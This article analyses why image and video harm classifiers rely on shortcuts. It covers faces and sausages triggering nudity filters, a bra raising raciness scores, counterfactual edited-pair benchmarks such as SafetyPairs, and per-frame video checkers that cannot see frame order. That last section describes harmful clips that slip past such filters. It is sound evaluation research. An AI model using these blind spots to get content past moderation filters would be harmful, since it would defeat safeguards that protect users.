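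Stable Diffusion's filter responded less to faces. It flagged several pictures of sausages and bananas. It also flagged pictures of doughnuts in which the map was reddest around the hole. When it flagged people eating, its maps centred on the food, while the convolutional network's maps centred on the mouth and face. Neither of the other filters flagged any of the pictures of food alone.

Sausages don't usually accompany nudity, so this error differs from the one about faces. Leu and colleagues suggest that some forbidden concepts may have embeddings close to those of similarly shaped objects. The link could also be partly verbal, because CLIP learned from captions and people often make sexual jokes about sausages and bananas. Pictures of sliced sausage would help separate the two explanations because they show the same food without the shape.

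A saliency map shows where a classifier responds but not which property it responds to. A red patch over a woman's face could be due to skin colour, smooth texture, lipstick, an open mouth, the closeness of the camera or her gender. RISE hides or reveals all of these together. Grad-CAM's weights show that a filter's pattern raised the score, but not what the pattern was. To tell which property matters, a tester has to change only one inside the red region, for example by removing the lipstick.

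The choice of pictures also limits what the maps can show. Leu and colleagues show examples of errors but don't say how many maps fit each theme, and they don't show maps for the thousands of pictures of women that passed. A woman's face might be the reddest part of those maps too, because it is the most distinctive thing in the picture. The maps fit the gender gap well, but alone they would be weak evidence that faces caused the errors.

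### A bra worn and a bra held

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes a small experiment that came closer to changing one thing at a time. Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur who co-wrote the article, photographed himself in long trousers with a bare chest. Microsoft's image tool scored the picture below 22% for raciness, or sexual suggestiveness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was next to him instead.

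Gender and skin tone can't explain the change in score, because the man was the same. More bare skin can't explain it either, since the bra covered some of his chest. The score stayed high when he held the bra instead of wearing it, so the tool seems to have responded to the bra itself and not to how he was dressed.

The experiment used one man, and the article gives one score for each situation. He took a new photograph each time, so his pose, the light and the framing may also have changed, although small differences in pose or lighting are unlikely to explain a jump of more than 75 points. The experiment had no control in which he held up something harmless of about the same size, such as a T-shirt, so we can't rule out that the tool reacts to anything held beside a bare chest.

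High scores from this tool don't always mean much. In October 2021, a developer reported in *Azure computer vision and text moderation scoring criteria* (2JK, 2021) that a picture of a flag had scored above 0.8 for raciness, although the tool still didn't classify it as racy. The Guardian's scores of 97% and 99% are higher, but they would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of a few hundred ordinary photographs.

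The Guardian also compared pictures of different people. Microsoft's tool gave a score of 96% to a picture of two women in underwear and 14% to one of two men in underwear. It classified a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, and a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. Amazon's tool labelled the examination picture "explicit nudity", and Google's gave it the highest possible score for raciness. These cases suggest that the bra result wasn't a complete fluke. But the pictures differ in many ways at once, and the journalists selected them from hundreds without publishing overall rates.

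Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that initial results from the company's investigation did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women than for men. This doesn't contradict the bra test, because a tool could respond strongly to bras and still have similar false positive rates for women and men across many pictures, particularly if Microsoft counts flagging a woman in a bra as correct. The article gives no figures from the investigation.

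### What "racy" means

Whether the bra is a shortcut depends on what the tool is supposed to detect. Microsoft defines racy images as "sexually suggestive in nature" and often less explicit than adult ones, without mentioning any garment. Google Cloud says racy content may include "skimpy or sheer clothing". Under Google's definition, a person wearing only a bra on top could reasonably count as racy, and the bra would be part of the content described, but a bra in someone's hand is harder to fit under that definition.

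The moderation company Hive publishes much more detailed rules in *Visual Moderation*. The class for female underwear requires someone to be wearing it, so it excludes a bra on a hanger or on the floor. The broad class for suggestive images includes shirtless men. All three of Mauro's photographs would probably count as suggestive under these rules, so the error would be the low score for his bare chest. The rules also class frames from pornographic films as clean if they contain no nudity or sexual content, which means the label shouldn't depend on context. The rules define the correct labels, but Hive's classifier may not follow them.

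Abeba Birhane, an expert on large image datasets, told The Guardian that raciness has no single uncontested definition because it varies between cultures. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that the training pictures had been labelled by straight men who saw a man exercising as fit but a woman exercising as racy. If so, the classifier may have accurately learned flawed labels, and training it on more varied pictures labelled the same way wouldn't fix the problem.

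A shortcut is the better explanation for the held bra's racy rating, unless the labellers also treated unworn underwear as racy. Bras in pictures are usually being worn, so a classifier could score well by detecting the garment without learning to distinguish worn bras from unworn ones.

Google Cloud has written that its classifier is trained not to flag medical nudity and is "quite effective" at recognising swimsuit and lingerie photographs as non-pornographic. The breast examination's high score for raciness doesn't contradict this, because pornography and raciness are separate labels, but a platform that hides everything labelled racy would still hide the examination.

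No retest of the bra photographs seems to have been published. The old scores may no longer hold, because Microsoft now directs developers to a newer moderation service. Commercial filters can also change a lot in a short time. HUMAN Protocol ran the same test of Google's filter twice and counted 15 false positives in 2025 and 435 in 2026. The company runs a marketplace for human labelling work, so it has an interest in the result.

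### Guns and surroundings

Violence classifiers may similarly rely on objects. In *What counts as harm?* (2026), Tranchese ran commercial moderation tools on 100 thumbnails from pornography sites. The tools flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. A gun is easier to recognise than strangulation, which depends on what one person's hands are doing to another person.

A shortcut is only one possible reason for this pattern. Some policies forbid weapons outright, so flagging a gun is correct under those policies. The tools may also have recognised the strangulation scenes as sexual and put them in that category alone. Filters also differ in how they respond to guns. In HUMAN Protocol's tests, Google's filter did not class a picture of someone firing a gun as violent in either year. To check whether a tool relies on guns, a tester could run it on pictures of guns in display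 cases and of assaults without weapons.

Harmless surroundings may also lead a filter to miss real nudity. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that filters missed between 4.1% and 36% of sexual images in a collection with varied harmless surroundings.

### Context or colour

Low-level cues are a poor explanation for most of the errors. A face, a bra and a gun are contextual cues, though in principle a classifier might be responding to something simpler that comes with them, such as the smooth texture of a face in close-up or the lace on a bra. But if the classifiers relied on skin colour and smoothness, Mauro's bare chest should have scored higher than his chest in a bra, and the CLIP classifier's map should have focused more on the undressed man. Commercial services also kept nearly all their verdicts on sexual images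 in the greyscale test by Alecci and colleagues.

The gap between lighter and darker skin is the main exception, since colour itself could cause it. A tester could check by taking photographs that Stable Diffusion's filter wrongly flagged and darkening only the skin. If most of the false positives disappeared, the filter would be relying on skin colour.

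## Paired image edits that isolate the deciding feature

A photograph and a copy in which only the skin has been darkened form a counterfactual pair. Testers can use such pairs for two tests. One test removes the harm, for example by replacing a cut hand with a healthy one, and the classifier's verdict should change from unsafe to safe. The other changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of a sauce stain or the wall behind it, and the verdict should stay the same. *A²Safe* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to train a system that answers questions about images.

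Each test has its own error rate:

missed-change rate = 1 − (pairs where the harmful image gets "unsafe" and the edited one "safe") / (all pairs)

false-change rate = (pairs where the two images get different verdicts) / (all pairs)

Either rate can be misleading on its own. The first test in the table uses photographs of bleeding wounds and copies without the wound or the blood. The second uses photographs of ketchup stains and copies in which the ketchup looks like mustard.

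| Hypothetical classifier | Missed-change rate | False-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every image safe | 100% | 0% |
| Flags every image with a lot of red | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin for each image | 75% | 50% |
| Recognises injuries perfectly | 0% | 0% |

The rule that checks only for red passes the first test because removing the blood also removes the red, and the classifier that labels everything safe passes the second because its output never changes.

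### How SafetyPairs makes a pair

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) ran the first test with 1,510 pairs. They started with unsafe images from the LlavaGuard dataset, each with the policy it violated and a written rationale for its label. A vision-language model captioned each image, and GPT-4o then used the caption, policy and rationale to write an edit instruction of fewer than 15 words. The edit had to be as small as possible and leave the composition unchanged. One example in GPT-4o's prompt replaces a lit cigarette in a child's hand with a pencil.

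The image editor FLUX.1 Kontext followed each instruction four times, with different random seeds. GPT-4o wrote roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit. Some checked the change, such as whether the child was now holding a pencil, and others checked that the rest of the scene was the same. GPT-4o then answered the questions by looking at the edited image, and any edit with a wrong answer was rejected. This check caught one edit that had needlessly altered a flag. All the questions were about concrete details, because asking whether the image was safe would have relied on the ability that the benchmark tests.

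This automatic check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then looked at the rest and rejected 23%, so about 22% of all attempted edits passed both checks. Some of these were different edits of the same image, so the number of unique pairs was even lower.

Human reviewers checked whether the edit matched its instruction, which doesn't guarantee that the result is safe. In another example from GPT-4o's prompt, a masked attacker with a knife has cornered a terrified man, and the suggested edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat. The edited image would pass questions about the knife and the bat, but it would still show an attack, which the policy forbids. If pairs like this reached the benchmark, a model that correctly called both images unsafe would lose a point. We can't tell from the example how many such pairs there are.

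### Image accuracy and pair accuracy

Suppose that a classifier judges 100 pairs. It gets both images right in 40 pairs, calls both safe in 45, calls both unsafe in 12 and gets both wrong in 3. It is right about 80 + 45 + 12 = 137 of the 200 images, an accuracy of 68.5%, but it gets only 40% of the pairs right. Two identical verdicts always include one correct one, so the classifier earns half marks whenever it fails to respond to the edit. The two measures are related as follows:

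pair accuracy = 2 × image accuracy − 1 + share of pairs with both images wrong

Here that is 1.37 − 1 + 0.03 = 0.40.

Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models one image at a time with the relevant policy and asked for a yes or no. The last column of the table gives a range, calculated from their results, for the share of pairs in which the model judged both images correctly. The lower limit assumes that the model never got both images of a pair wrong. The upper limit is the share of harmful images it flagged, because getting a pair right requires flagging the harmful image.

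| Model | Image accuracy (%) | Harmful images flagged (%) | Pairs with both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 73.0 | 64.2 | 46.0–64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 69.9 | 61.7 | 39.8–61.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.1 | 43.6 | 34.2–43.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 67.0 | 47.0 | 34.0–47.0 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 64.3 | 37.1 | 28.6–37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 63.2 | 37.0 | 26.4–37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 39.2 | 26.2–39.2 |
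| InternVL3 (14B) | 57.9 | 20.9 | 15.8–20.9 |

The most common error by far was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe. Getting both images wrong was the least common, so the true pair accuracies are in the lower half of these ranges. Guessing at random on each image would get 25% of pairs right, so the larger InternVL3 did worse than chance on pairs, although it beat chance on single images. Three of the open models came in two sizes, and in each case the larger version did worse than the smaller one because it flagged fewer harmful images.

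These models are now old, but a newer benchmark, *GuardianBench* (2026), found a similar pattern in a different task, judging instructions for a robot. Each pair keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction so that one version is safe and the other isn't. On average, the 13 main models got both versions right in 24.1% of the 1,512 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 70.0%, and got both wrong in 5.9%. By the formula above, their average accuracy on single items is 59.1%.

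Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, edited unsafe images into safe ones and had people label all the images under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. The set has only about 60 pairs. The guard models did poorly, with overall F1 scores of 27.5 for ShieldGemma 2 and 44.2 for a 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard. Qwen2.5-VL (7B), which has no special safety training, scored 48.7. Some of these errors come from ignoring an unusual policy rather than missing the edit. For example, Llama Guard scored 100 under the policy that allowed everything and 0 under three others.

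### Whether the pairs are harder than ordinary images

All eight models were less accurate on SafetyPairs than on the LlavaGuard dataset, by 3.3 points on average. Helbling and colleagues conclude that the pairs are harder to classify, but the models saw each image separately, and the harmful half of SafetyPairs consists of unedited LlavaGuard images.

The published precision and recall figures show that the whole drop came from the original harmful images. On average, the models flagged 51.6% of the harmful images in LlavaGuard and 43.8% of those in SafetyPairs. They wrongly flagged about 13.7% of the safe images in LlavaGuard and 12.4% of the edited images in SafetyPairs, so the edited images were no harder than ordinary safe ones.

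The selection process probably explains this. An image could enter the benchmark only if a short instruction was enough to remove the harm, which favours small objects such as a knife, and these are easier to miss than a street full of rioters. The pair accuracies are still low, but the drop from one dataset to the other is poor evidence that the similarity within pairs confuses models.

Helbling and colleagues measured similarity more directly, using the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5 to compute the cosine similarity of the two images in each SafetyPairs pair. For comparison, they matched LlavaGuard images with the most similar images that had the opposite label. The SafetyPairs images were more similar on average than the LlavaGuard matches, and LLaVA 1.5 made more errors when the two images in a pair were more similar.

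Perhaps the encoder loses the detail that distinguishes the two images, so the language model never receives it. Small edits produce similar embeddings, but they also usually involve small objects, which could be hard to spot for other reasons. Comparing pairs with edits of the same size but different embedding similarity would help separate these explanations.

### What a missed change means

When a classifier labels both images safe, the harmful content did not change its label, but the error doesn't show that the classifier relies on colour, texture or any other particular feature. The knife may have become too small to detect when the classifier shrank the image, or the classifier may have recognised the knife but misapplied the policy.

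A classifier may also miss a harmful image because the threshold is too high, even if the image scores well above its edited copy. Helbling and colleagues compared four models across all thresholds and found that SafetyPairs was still harder than LlavaGuard. A bad threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, but it could explain errors on particular pairs. A tester can check this by counting how often the harmful image scores higher than its edited copy.

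If the classifier calls both images unsafe, that is better evidence of a shortcut, provided the edited image really is safe, because something left in the image must have been enough to trigger the flag. Suppose an editor replaces a masked man's knife with a phone and the classifier still flags the picture. The mask, the dark alley or the grain of the photograph could be responsible. To find out which, the tester needs to run the second test, with separate edits that remove the mask, brighten the alley and smooth out the grain. If brightening the alley alone removes the flag, the classifier relied on a low-level cue. The Guardian's photographs of a man with and without a bra were a rough version of this test for a contextual cue.

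*EviSafe* (2026) contains 903 images edited to change the evidence of risk in the original. Like SafetyPairs, it can measure how often a harm classifier misses a relevant change, but not how often the classifier changes its verdict after an irrelevant one. Measuring this false-change rate would require a large set of images with irrelevant edits, including harmful images that remain harmful.

### Traces left by the editor

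SafetyPairs makes each safe image by editing an unsafe original. Helbling and colleagues chose this direction because the results looked more realistic and because it avoided creating new harmful images. But image editors can leave traces, such as unusual smoothness or slightly altered colours. A classifier trained on the pairs could learn to treat these traces as a sign of safety, which would be a new shortcut.

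The traces can also appear outside the part of the picture that was supposed to change. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes 60 image pairs, each with a mask marking the intended edit. In 46 of them, the editor also changed pixels outside the mask.

Helbling and colleagues report no control for traces left by editing, such as a harmless edit to each unsafe image. Still, the eight models flagged edited images about as often as ordinary safe ones, which suggests that the traces did not noticeably shift the verdicts in either direction.

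The other result comes from training linear probes, simple classifiers similar to logistic regression, on embeddings from four image encoders, including CLIP. The researchers used 2 to 32 images per class from LlavaGuard and added edited, safe versions of the unsafe ones. Probes trained with the added images had higher F1 and AUC than probes trained without them.

The probes were tested on unedited LlavaGuard images they had not seen. Learning only to detect editing would not have helped on these images, so the probes must have learned something useful from the edited ones. But some of the gain may have come from the larger training set rather than from learning about the harmful feature. With so few examples, almost any additional safe images might have helped. A fairer comparison would add the same number of ordinary safe images.

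Piao and colleagues' training result is harder to interpret because they edited the training and test images in the same way. Training on edited images raised their model's overall score from 45.6 to 49.4. Its accuracy rose by 10.2 points under the policy that allowed everything, where a model can improve just by flagging fewer images. Its F1 scores under the other four policies rose by only 0.7 to 2.8 points. The untrained model they started from had already scored 48.7 overall, so the result is weak evidence that the edits taught the model what makes an image harmful.

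*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by editing in both directions. Its dataset has 10,115 pairs, each with one written question and two images, and the question is harmless with one image and unsafe with the other. Some pairs were made by editing the unsafe image and others by editing the safe one, so edited images appear under both labels. This works only if the two directions are about equally common. If 80% of the edits went from unsafe to safe, a classifier could still be right 80% of the time by treating edited images as safe and originals as unsafe.

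Wu and colleagues also trained a model on pairs in which a random crop of the preferred image replaced the other image. The model trained on the proper pairs struck a better balance between safe answers and needless refusals. That supports using meaningful edits, but the comparison doesn't test whether editing in both directions removed the effect of traces. The labels came from a majority vote of three models, so they may include mistakes that the models share.

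Another check is to repeat the test with real photographs. *GuardianBench* did this with 50 photographs, each paired with a safe and an unsafe instruction. The 13 models' accuracy on the photographs correlated with their accuracy on the main benchmark (0.74), and they still failed most of the pairs, so the main result is unlikely to be just an effect of using generated images. A similar check for harm classifiers could use staged photographs, taken from a tripod with and without a fake wound.

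### Finding cues worth editing

Testers can't edit every detail of every picture, so the second test usually starts with a suspicion about which details affect the classifier's decision. Leu and colleagues came to suspect faces and sausages by looking through errors and saliency maps. Other methods automate part of this search, although researchers developed the four below on other kinds of image models, not harm classifiers.

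*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses edited captions to guide image edits. One model captions a photograph, and a language model changes a single element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as photograph or painting. An image generator redraws the photograph to match. The tester compares the classifier's accuracy before and after each type of edit. In one example, the tests showed that an ImageNet network's ability to recognise a dog sled depended heavily on the breed of the dogs.

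The edits must leave the correct answer unchanged, so LANCE discards any caption edit that is too close in meaning to the correct category. That works for dog sleds, but under a harm policy, changing only the background may also change the correct answer. For example, moving a fight from a street to a boxing ring may make the picture acceptable. LANCE also uses CLIP to check that the image changed in the same way as the caption, which may favour edits that CLIP-based harm classifiers can easily detect. Captions also seldom mention low-level cues such as contrast or grain.

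Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for cues by location. The vision transformer they tested turns each of a picture's 196 patches into a token, or list of numbers. They remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct category falls:

Δ_k = p − p_−k

Here p is the probability with all the tokens and p_−k is the probability without token k. Removing a token avoids a problem with covering part of a picture in grey or black, which is that the model may react to the grey patch itself. The researchers then compare the patches inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object:

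maximum index = (largest Δ outside the box) / (largest Δ inside the box)

A second index uses averages instead of maximums. Suppose the most important patch outside the box is on a watermark and has a Δ of 0.30, while the most important patch on the object has a Δ of 0.10. The maximum index is 3, which suggests the model relies on the watermark. The average index could still be well below 1, because most of the background has no effect. Kang and colleagues found ImageNet pictures in which watermarks mattered more than the object.

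Three models with the same architecture all classified the same 26,317 pictures correctly. On these pictures, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the model trained on labelled pictures in the usual way, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two that had first learned from unlabelled pictures. The training method therefore affected how much the models relied on surroundings, even when their answers were the same.

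A high index doesn't always indicate a shortcut. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. For a harm classifier, someone would have to decide where to draw the box around a riot. Removing tokens one at a time can also miss large cues. If any one of ten red patches is enough to trigger a flag, removing one doesn't change the result. Like a saliency map, the method shows which part of an image matters but not which property of that part. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial services.

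Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for objects and descriptions that are unusually common among a model's top results. They start with a model such as CLIP, which ranks images by how well they match a text query. Another model captions every image, and a language model extracts words such as "smiling" or "black shirt" and groups those with the same meaning. The score for each term e is

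Δ(e) = (share of the top-ranked images with e) − (share of all images with e)

Smiling faces were over-represented among the top results for the query "good person". In a separate test with the query "person", Parent and colleagues found 15 strong associations that they could also check on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction there.

Captions contain mistakes, but the researchers show that these needn't reverse the result. If the captions mention e in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected score is

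Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12 points. The sign is right as long as α is larger than β. Both results assume that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate in the top-ranked images as in the rest. If it tends to report a knife whenever a scene looks violent, it could create a false association between knives and high violence scores.

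The method can also detect a low-level cue if it is obvious enough to appear in captions. Parent and colleagues converted a random half of a set of television pictures to greyscale and used CLIP to search for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 was greyscale. If greyscale had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about one in a million. When they removed the part of the query's embedding that corresponded to black and white, colour and greyscale pictures appeared about equally often, which confirms that greyscale had affected the ranking.

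A tester could apply the same comparison to a harm classifier by ranking thousands of harmless photographs by unsafe score. If sausages appeared in 1% of all the photographs and 15% of the top 200, they would be an obvious thing to edit next. The edit would still be necessary because sausages might tend to appear in close-ups of people eating, and the classifier might be reacting to the close-ups instead.

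The classifier can also guide the search for edits. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) altered portraits until a classifier for smiling or youth changed its answer, while keeping the changes small and visible to people. Anything that changes along with the smile may be a cue the classifier uses. But Jeanneret and colleagues warn that facial attributes are correlated in the standard dataset, so it is hard to tell whether an additional change reflects the classifier or the data.

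### When the editor removes too much

Image-editing models learn correlations from their training data. If rifles usually appear with camouflage uniforms in that data, a model asked to remove a rifle may remove the uniform as well. A classifier that relied only on uniforms would then change its output and appear to have recognised the rifle, so the test would miss the shortcut.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the two tend to appear together. When the researchers used LANCE's approach to edit a collapsed lung out of an X-ray, the drain could disappear too.

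Their solution uses two masks. The edit mask marks the area where the editor should follow the instruction, in this case the collapsed lung. The keep mask marks what must not change, in this case the drain. The editor works by adding noise to the picture and then removing it in many small steps. After each step, the method restores the protected area:

new image = K × original + (1 − K) × edited

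K is 1 inside the keep mask and 0 elsewhere. "Original" means the original picture with the same amount of noise as the edited one. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible border around the edit.

The researchers used this method to make 628 X-rays that showed a drain but no collapsed lung. The real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the ordinary test set was right about only 17.9% of the edited images, so it had mostly been detecting drains. The researchers found a similar shortcut in a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. It was 99.1% accurate on the ordinary test set but only 5.5% accurate on images from which they had removed the signs of the disease.

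Traces left by the editor could also have caused these failures, so the researchers tested a second classifier for each disease, whose training made the shortcut less useful. The second lung classifier scored 93.7% on the ordinary test set and 81.7% on the edited images. The second COVID-19 classifier scored 74.4% and 76.0%, respectively. If the edits had made healthy lungs look diseased, these classifiers should have failed too. The first classifiers may have been more sensitive to traces, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. Testers of harm classifiers could use the same control, for example by running two filters on the same edited images.

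Pérez-García and colleagues note that some unwanted changes may remain even with masks, and that a drop in accuracy may reflect a poor edit rather than a weakness that would matter in practice. Drawing the masks also takes work. When the researchers used another editing program that chose the area automatically, that area often included the drain.

Masks also can't separate two cues that occupy the same pixels. A keep mask can protect a uniform while the editor removes a rifle, but it can't preserve the redness of a wound while the editor removes the wound. Colour is easier to test without a generative editor. A tester can draw a mask around the blood or the ketchup and shift only the hue inside it, which leaves the shape and the rest of the picture unchanged.

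## Video classifiers that judge frames instead of events

Editing a single picture can't test whether a classifier uses the order of frames in a video. Suppose a clip shows two people standing, then one with a hand on the other's shoulder, then the second person on the ground. It looks like a shove, but played backwards it looks like one person helping the other up. A violence policy would treat the two versions differently, although they contain the same frames.

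### Scoring frames one at a time

A per-frame checker reuses an image classifier on video. It takes a few frames from the clip, usually at fixed positions, scores each one separately and keeps the highest score:

b(V) = max(s(f_1), s(f_2), …, s(f_N))

V is the clip, f_1 to f_N are the sampled frames and s(f) is the classifier's score for a frame. The checker blocks the whole clip if b(V) is above the threshold. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a checker from public tools. It samples 8 of a clip's 97 frames, scores them with the CLIP-based classifier Q16 and blocks the clip if any score exceeds 0.45. Video services like this design because it is cheap and they can reuse their image filters unchanged.

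Taking the maximum frame score makes sense when one explicit frame is enough to break a policy. An average could hide that frame, since one score of 0.95 and seven of 0.05 average only 0.16.

But taking the maximum score across frames also gives each shortcut in the image classifier more chances to cause an error. If the classifier mistakes sausages for nudity, for example, one brief shot could get a whole cooking video blocked. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe frames, independently of one another, the checker would block 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of safe clips when it scored 8 frames, and 62% when it scored all 97. The real figures would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors come in clusters. An operator who scores more frames may still need a higher threshold to keep the same false positive rate.

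### Why reordering the frames changes nothing

Suppose that the checker scores all T frames, and let π be any reordering of them. Then

max_t s(f_π(t)) = max_t s(f_t)

because both sides take the maximum of the same T numbers.

The proof also works for models that average the embeddings of the frames and compute a score from the average:

Φ((1/T) Σ_t ψ(f_π(t))) = Φ((1/T) Σ_t ψ(f_t))

Here ψ(f) is the embedding of a frame and Φ is the part of the model that turns the average into a score. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the two sides are equal.

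Both kinds of model give the shove and the helping hand the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A better image classifier wouldn't help, because it would still score the same set of frames.

The proof doesn't cover a checker that samples frames. Suppose four frames would score 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the checker scores only the first and third. It passes the clip, but if the first two frames swap places, the sample includes the 0.9 frame and the checker blocks the clip. The verdict changes because the sample contains different frames, not because the checker takes their order into account. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring every frame, or by choosing the sample first and shuffling only those frames.

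Smoothing the scores over time also makes order matter a little. In *Detecting Violence in Video using Subclasses*, Li, Huo and colleagues (2016) smoothed the scores before taking the maximum, which lowers a high score that has low scores on either side. But if the smoothing treats earlier and later frames alike, a clip and its reverse still get the same result, so the classifier still can't tell the shove from the helping hand.

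Other video models add position information to each frame's embedding or process the frames in sequence. These models can use frame order, but their design alone doesn't show whether they do.

### What shuffled frames reveal

In a frame-shuffle test, researchers put a clip's frames in random order and measure how much the model's output changes. Cao and colleagues ran this test on X-CLIP, a video model based on CLIP that measures how well a clip matches a text. They used 168 real clips from six high-movement action classes and shuffled each clip eight times. Shuffling changed the average similarity score from 0.2429 to 0.2430.

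The change was statistically detectable but far too small to be useful for telling ordered clips from shuffled ones. The score's AUC on that task was 0.499, which is no better than guessing.

X-CLIP's scores may still have been right, because a shuffled clip of gymnastics still shows gymnastics and should match the text fairly well. A harder test would use descriptions that viewers can tell apart only by the order of the frames, such as "pushing someone over" and "helping someone up". Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even strong video models barely beat chance when researchers reversed the clips.

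To study harm, the researchers collected AI-generated clips that the per-frame checker had passed but that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL had rated harmful when given eight frames in order. They showed 61 of these clips and 64 harmless ones to 110 people. Each person saw the clips in only one form and rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers counted any rating above 50 as a decision to block.

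| What people saw | Selected clips blocked (%) | Harmless clips blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Eight still frames | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| Reversed video | 12.9 | 5.0 |
| Single frame | 9.8 | 4.6 |

People blocked even less of the reversed video than of the shuffled video, although reversed video plays smoothly and shuffled video flickers. Trouble following the video is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they blocked less, and the direction of events must have mattered. Smooth movement seems to have mattered less, because people who saw only eight still frames blocked 59.8% of the clips.

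Some of the harm was visible in individual frames, not only in their order. Cao and colleagues scored all 97 frames of each clip in a larger group of 107 such clips. In 35 clips, at least one frame that the sample of eight had missed was above the threshold, so scoring every frame would catch them. In the other 72, every frame passed. People shown single frames from clips of this second kind blocked 5.4% of them, about the same as for harmless clips.

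"Every frame passed" means only that Q16 flagged none of the frames. Qwen2.5-VL, shown 29 of these clips one frame at a time, flagged 24.1% of those 29. Some clips that seemed harmful only as a sequence may therefore contain frames that a better image model would catch.

### A detector that reads the order

Cao and colleagues also tested an order-aware detector, which reads the frames in sequence. It separated the selected clips from shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for per-frame checking and 0.84 for the human ratings.

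The detector used the same judge that had selected the clips for scoring high in their original order, so we would expect their scores to fall after almost any change. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is partly circular. The human ratings are better evidence that order mattered, although they were also of clips that the judge had selected. They don't show how common such clips are or how often people would disagree with a filter on ordinary videos.

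Hardly anyone uploads shuffled videos, so a useful filter has to tell harmful videos from harmless ones that also play in the right order, rather than tell a clip from its shuffled copy. The study didn't measure how many harmless videos the detector would wrongly flag.

The study used a reconstructed per-frame checker because companies don't reveal how their filters work. The checker's threshold came from only 30 harmless clips, and resampling those clips moved it anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often any particular service misses this kind of harm. A service that scores frames separately has this blind spot whatever its threshold, but one that already considers their order may not.

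### Where the fights come from

A video classifier trained on whole clips can learn how a fight unfolds, but whether it needs to depends on the training clips. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (Mumtaz, Ejaz and colleagues, 2022) names the shortage of public datasets as the field's biggest challenge, and a few small collections have had a large influence.

The Hockey Fight dataset has 1,000 clips from National Hockey League games, half with fights and half without. Each lasts under two seconds. *Efficient Two-Stream Network for Violence Detection Using Separable Convolutional LSTM* (2021) notes that the backgrounds are all similar. A classifier therefore can't use the ice to identify fights, but it might use other features of a single frame, because two players grappling in close-up look different from ten players spread across a rink.

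Movies Fight has a more serious flaw. Its 100 fights come from action films, while its 100 non-fights come from public datasets of everyday actions, as both Tirupattur and *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory* (2017) report. A classifier could do well by recognising the lighting, colours or picture quality of a film. ViSU has the same problem because its safe and unsafe images come from different sources. Calm scenes from the same films would have made a much better comparison.

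Cheng, Cai and Li (2019) avoided that mistake in *RWF-2000*. They searched YouTube in several languages for surveillance footage of violence, removed results that weren't from surveillance cameras, and cut the remaining 1,000 or so recordings into 2,000 five-second clips, half of them violent. When a recording supplied both a fight and a quiet moment at the same spot, a classifier could not use the background to tell them apart. But if the fights and the quiet moments mostly came from different recordings, it could still learn which places tend to have fights.

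Cheng and colleagues also tried to stop clips from the same recording from appearing in both the training and test sets. They wrote the reverse, that clips from one recording never appear in the same set, but this is presumably a slip, since they present the rule as a protection against leakage. They also compared the clips' colour histograms and checked the most similar clips by hand.

### Whether the models need movement

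Cheng and colleagues measured how much movement helped on RWF-2000. One part of their network took colour frames and another took optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between neighbouring frames. Colour frames alone gave 84.5% accuracy, optical flow alone gave 75.5%, and the two together gave 87.25%. The test set has 400 clips, so adding optical flow to the colour frames increased the number classified correctly by only 11.

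The colour network saw 64 frames together, so it could pick up movement from them. The result therefore doesn't mean that a still frame is almost enough. The researchers had also used optical flow to crop each clip to the area with the most movement, which helped the colour network find the action. They could have shuffled the colour frames to see how much of the 84.5% depended on their order.

Later methods have done better on RWF-2000. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) lists results of up to 95.25%. One of these methods, Structured Keypoint Pooling, reaches 93.40% using key points such as the positions of people's joints. A classifier can therefore do well on this dataset without relying on the background, but this doesn't show what classifiers that see the whole picture rely on.

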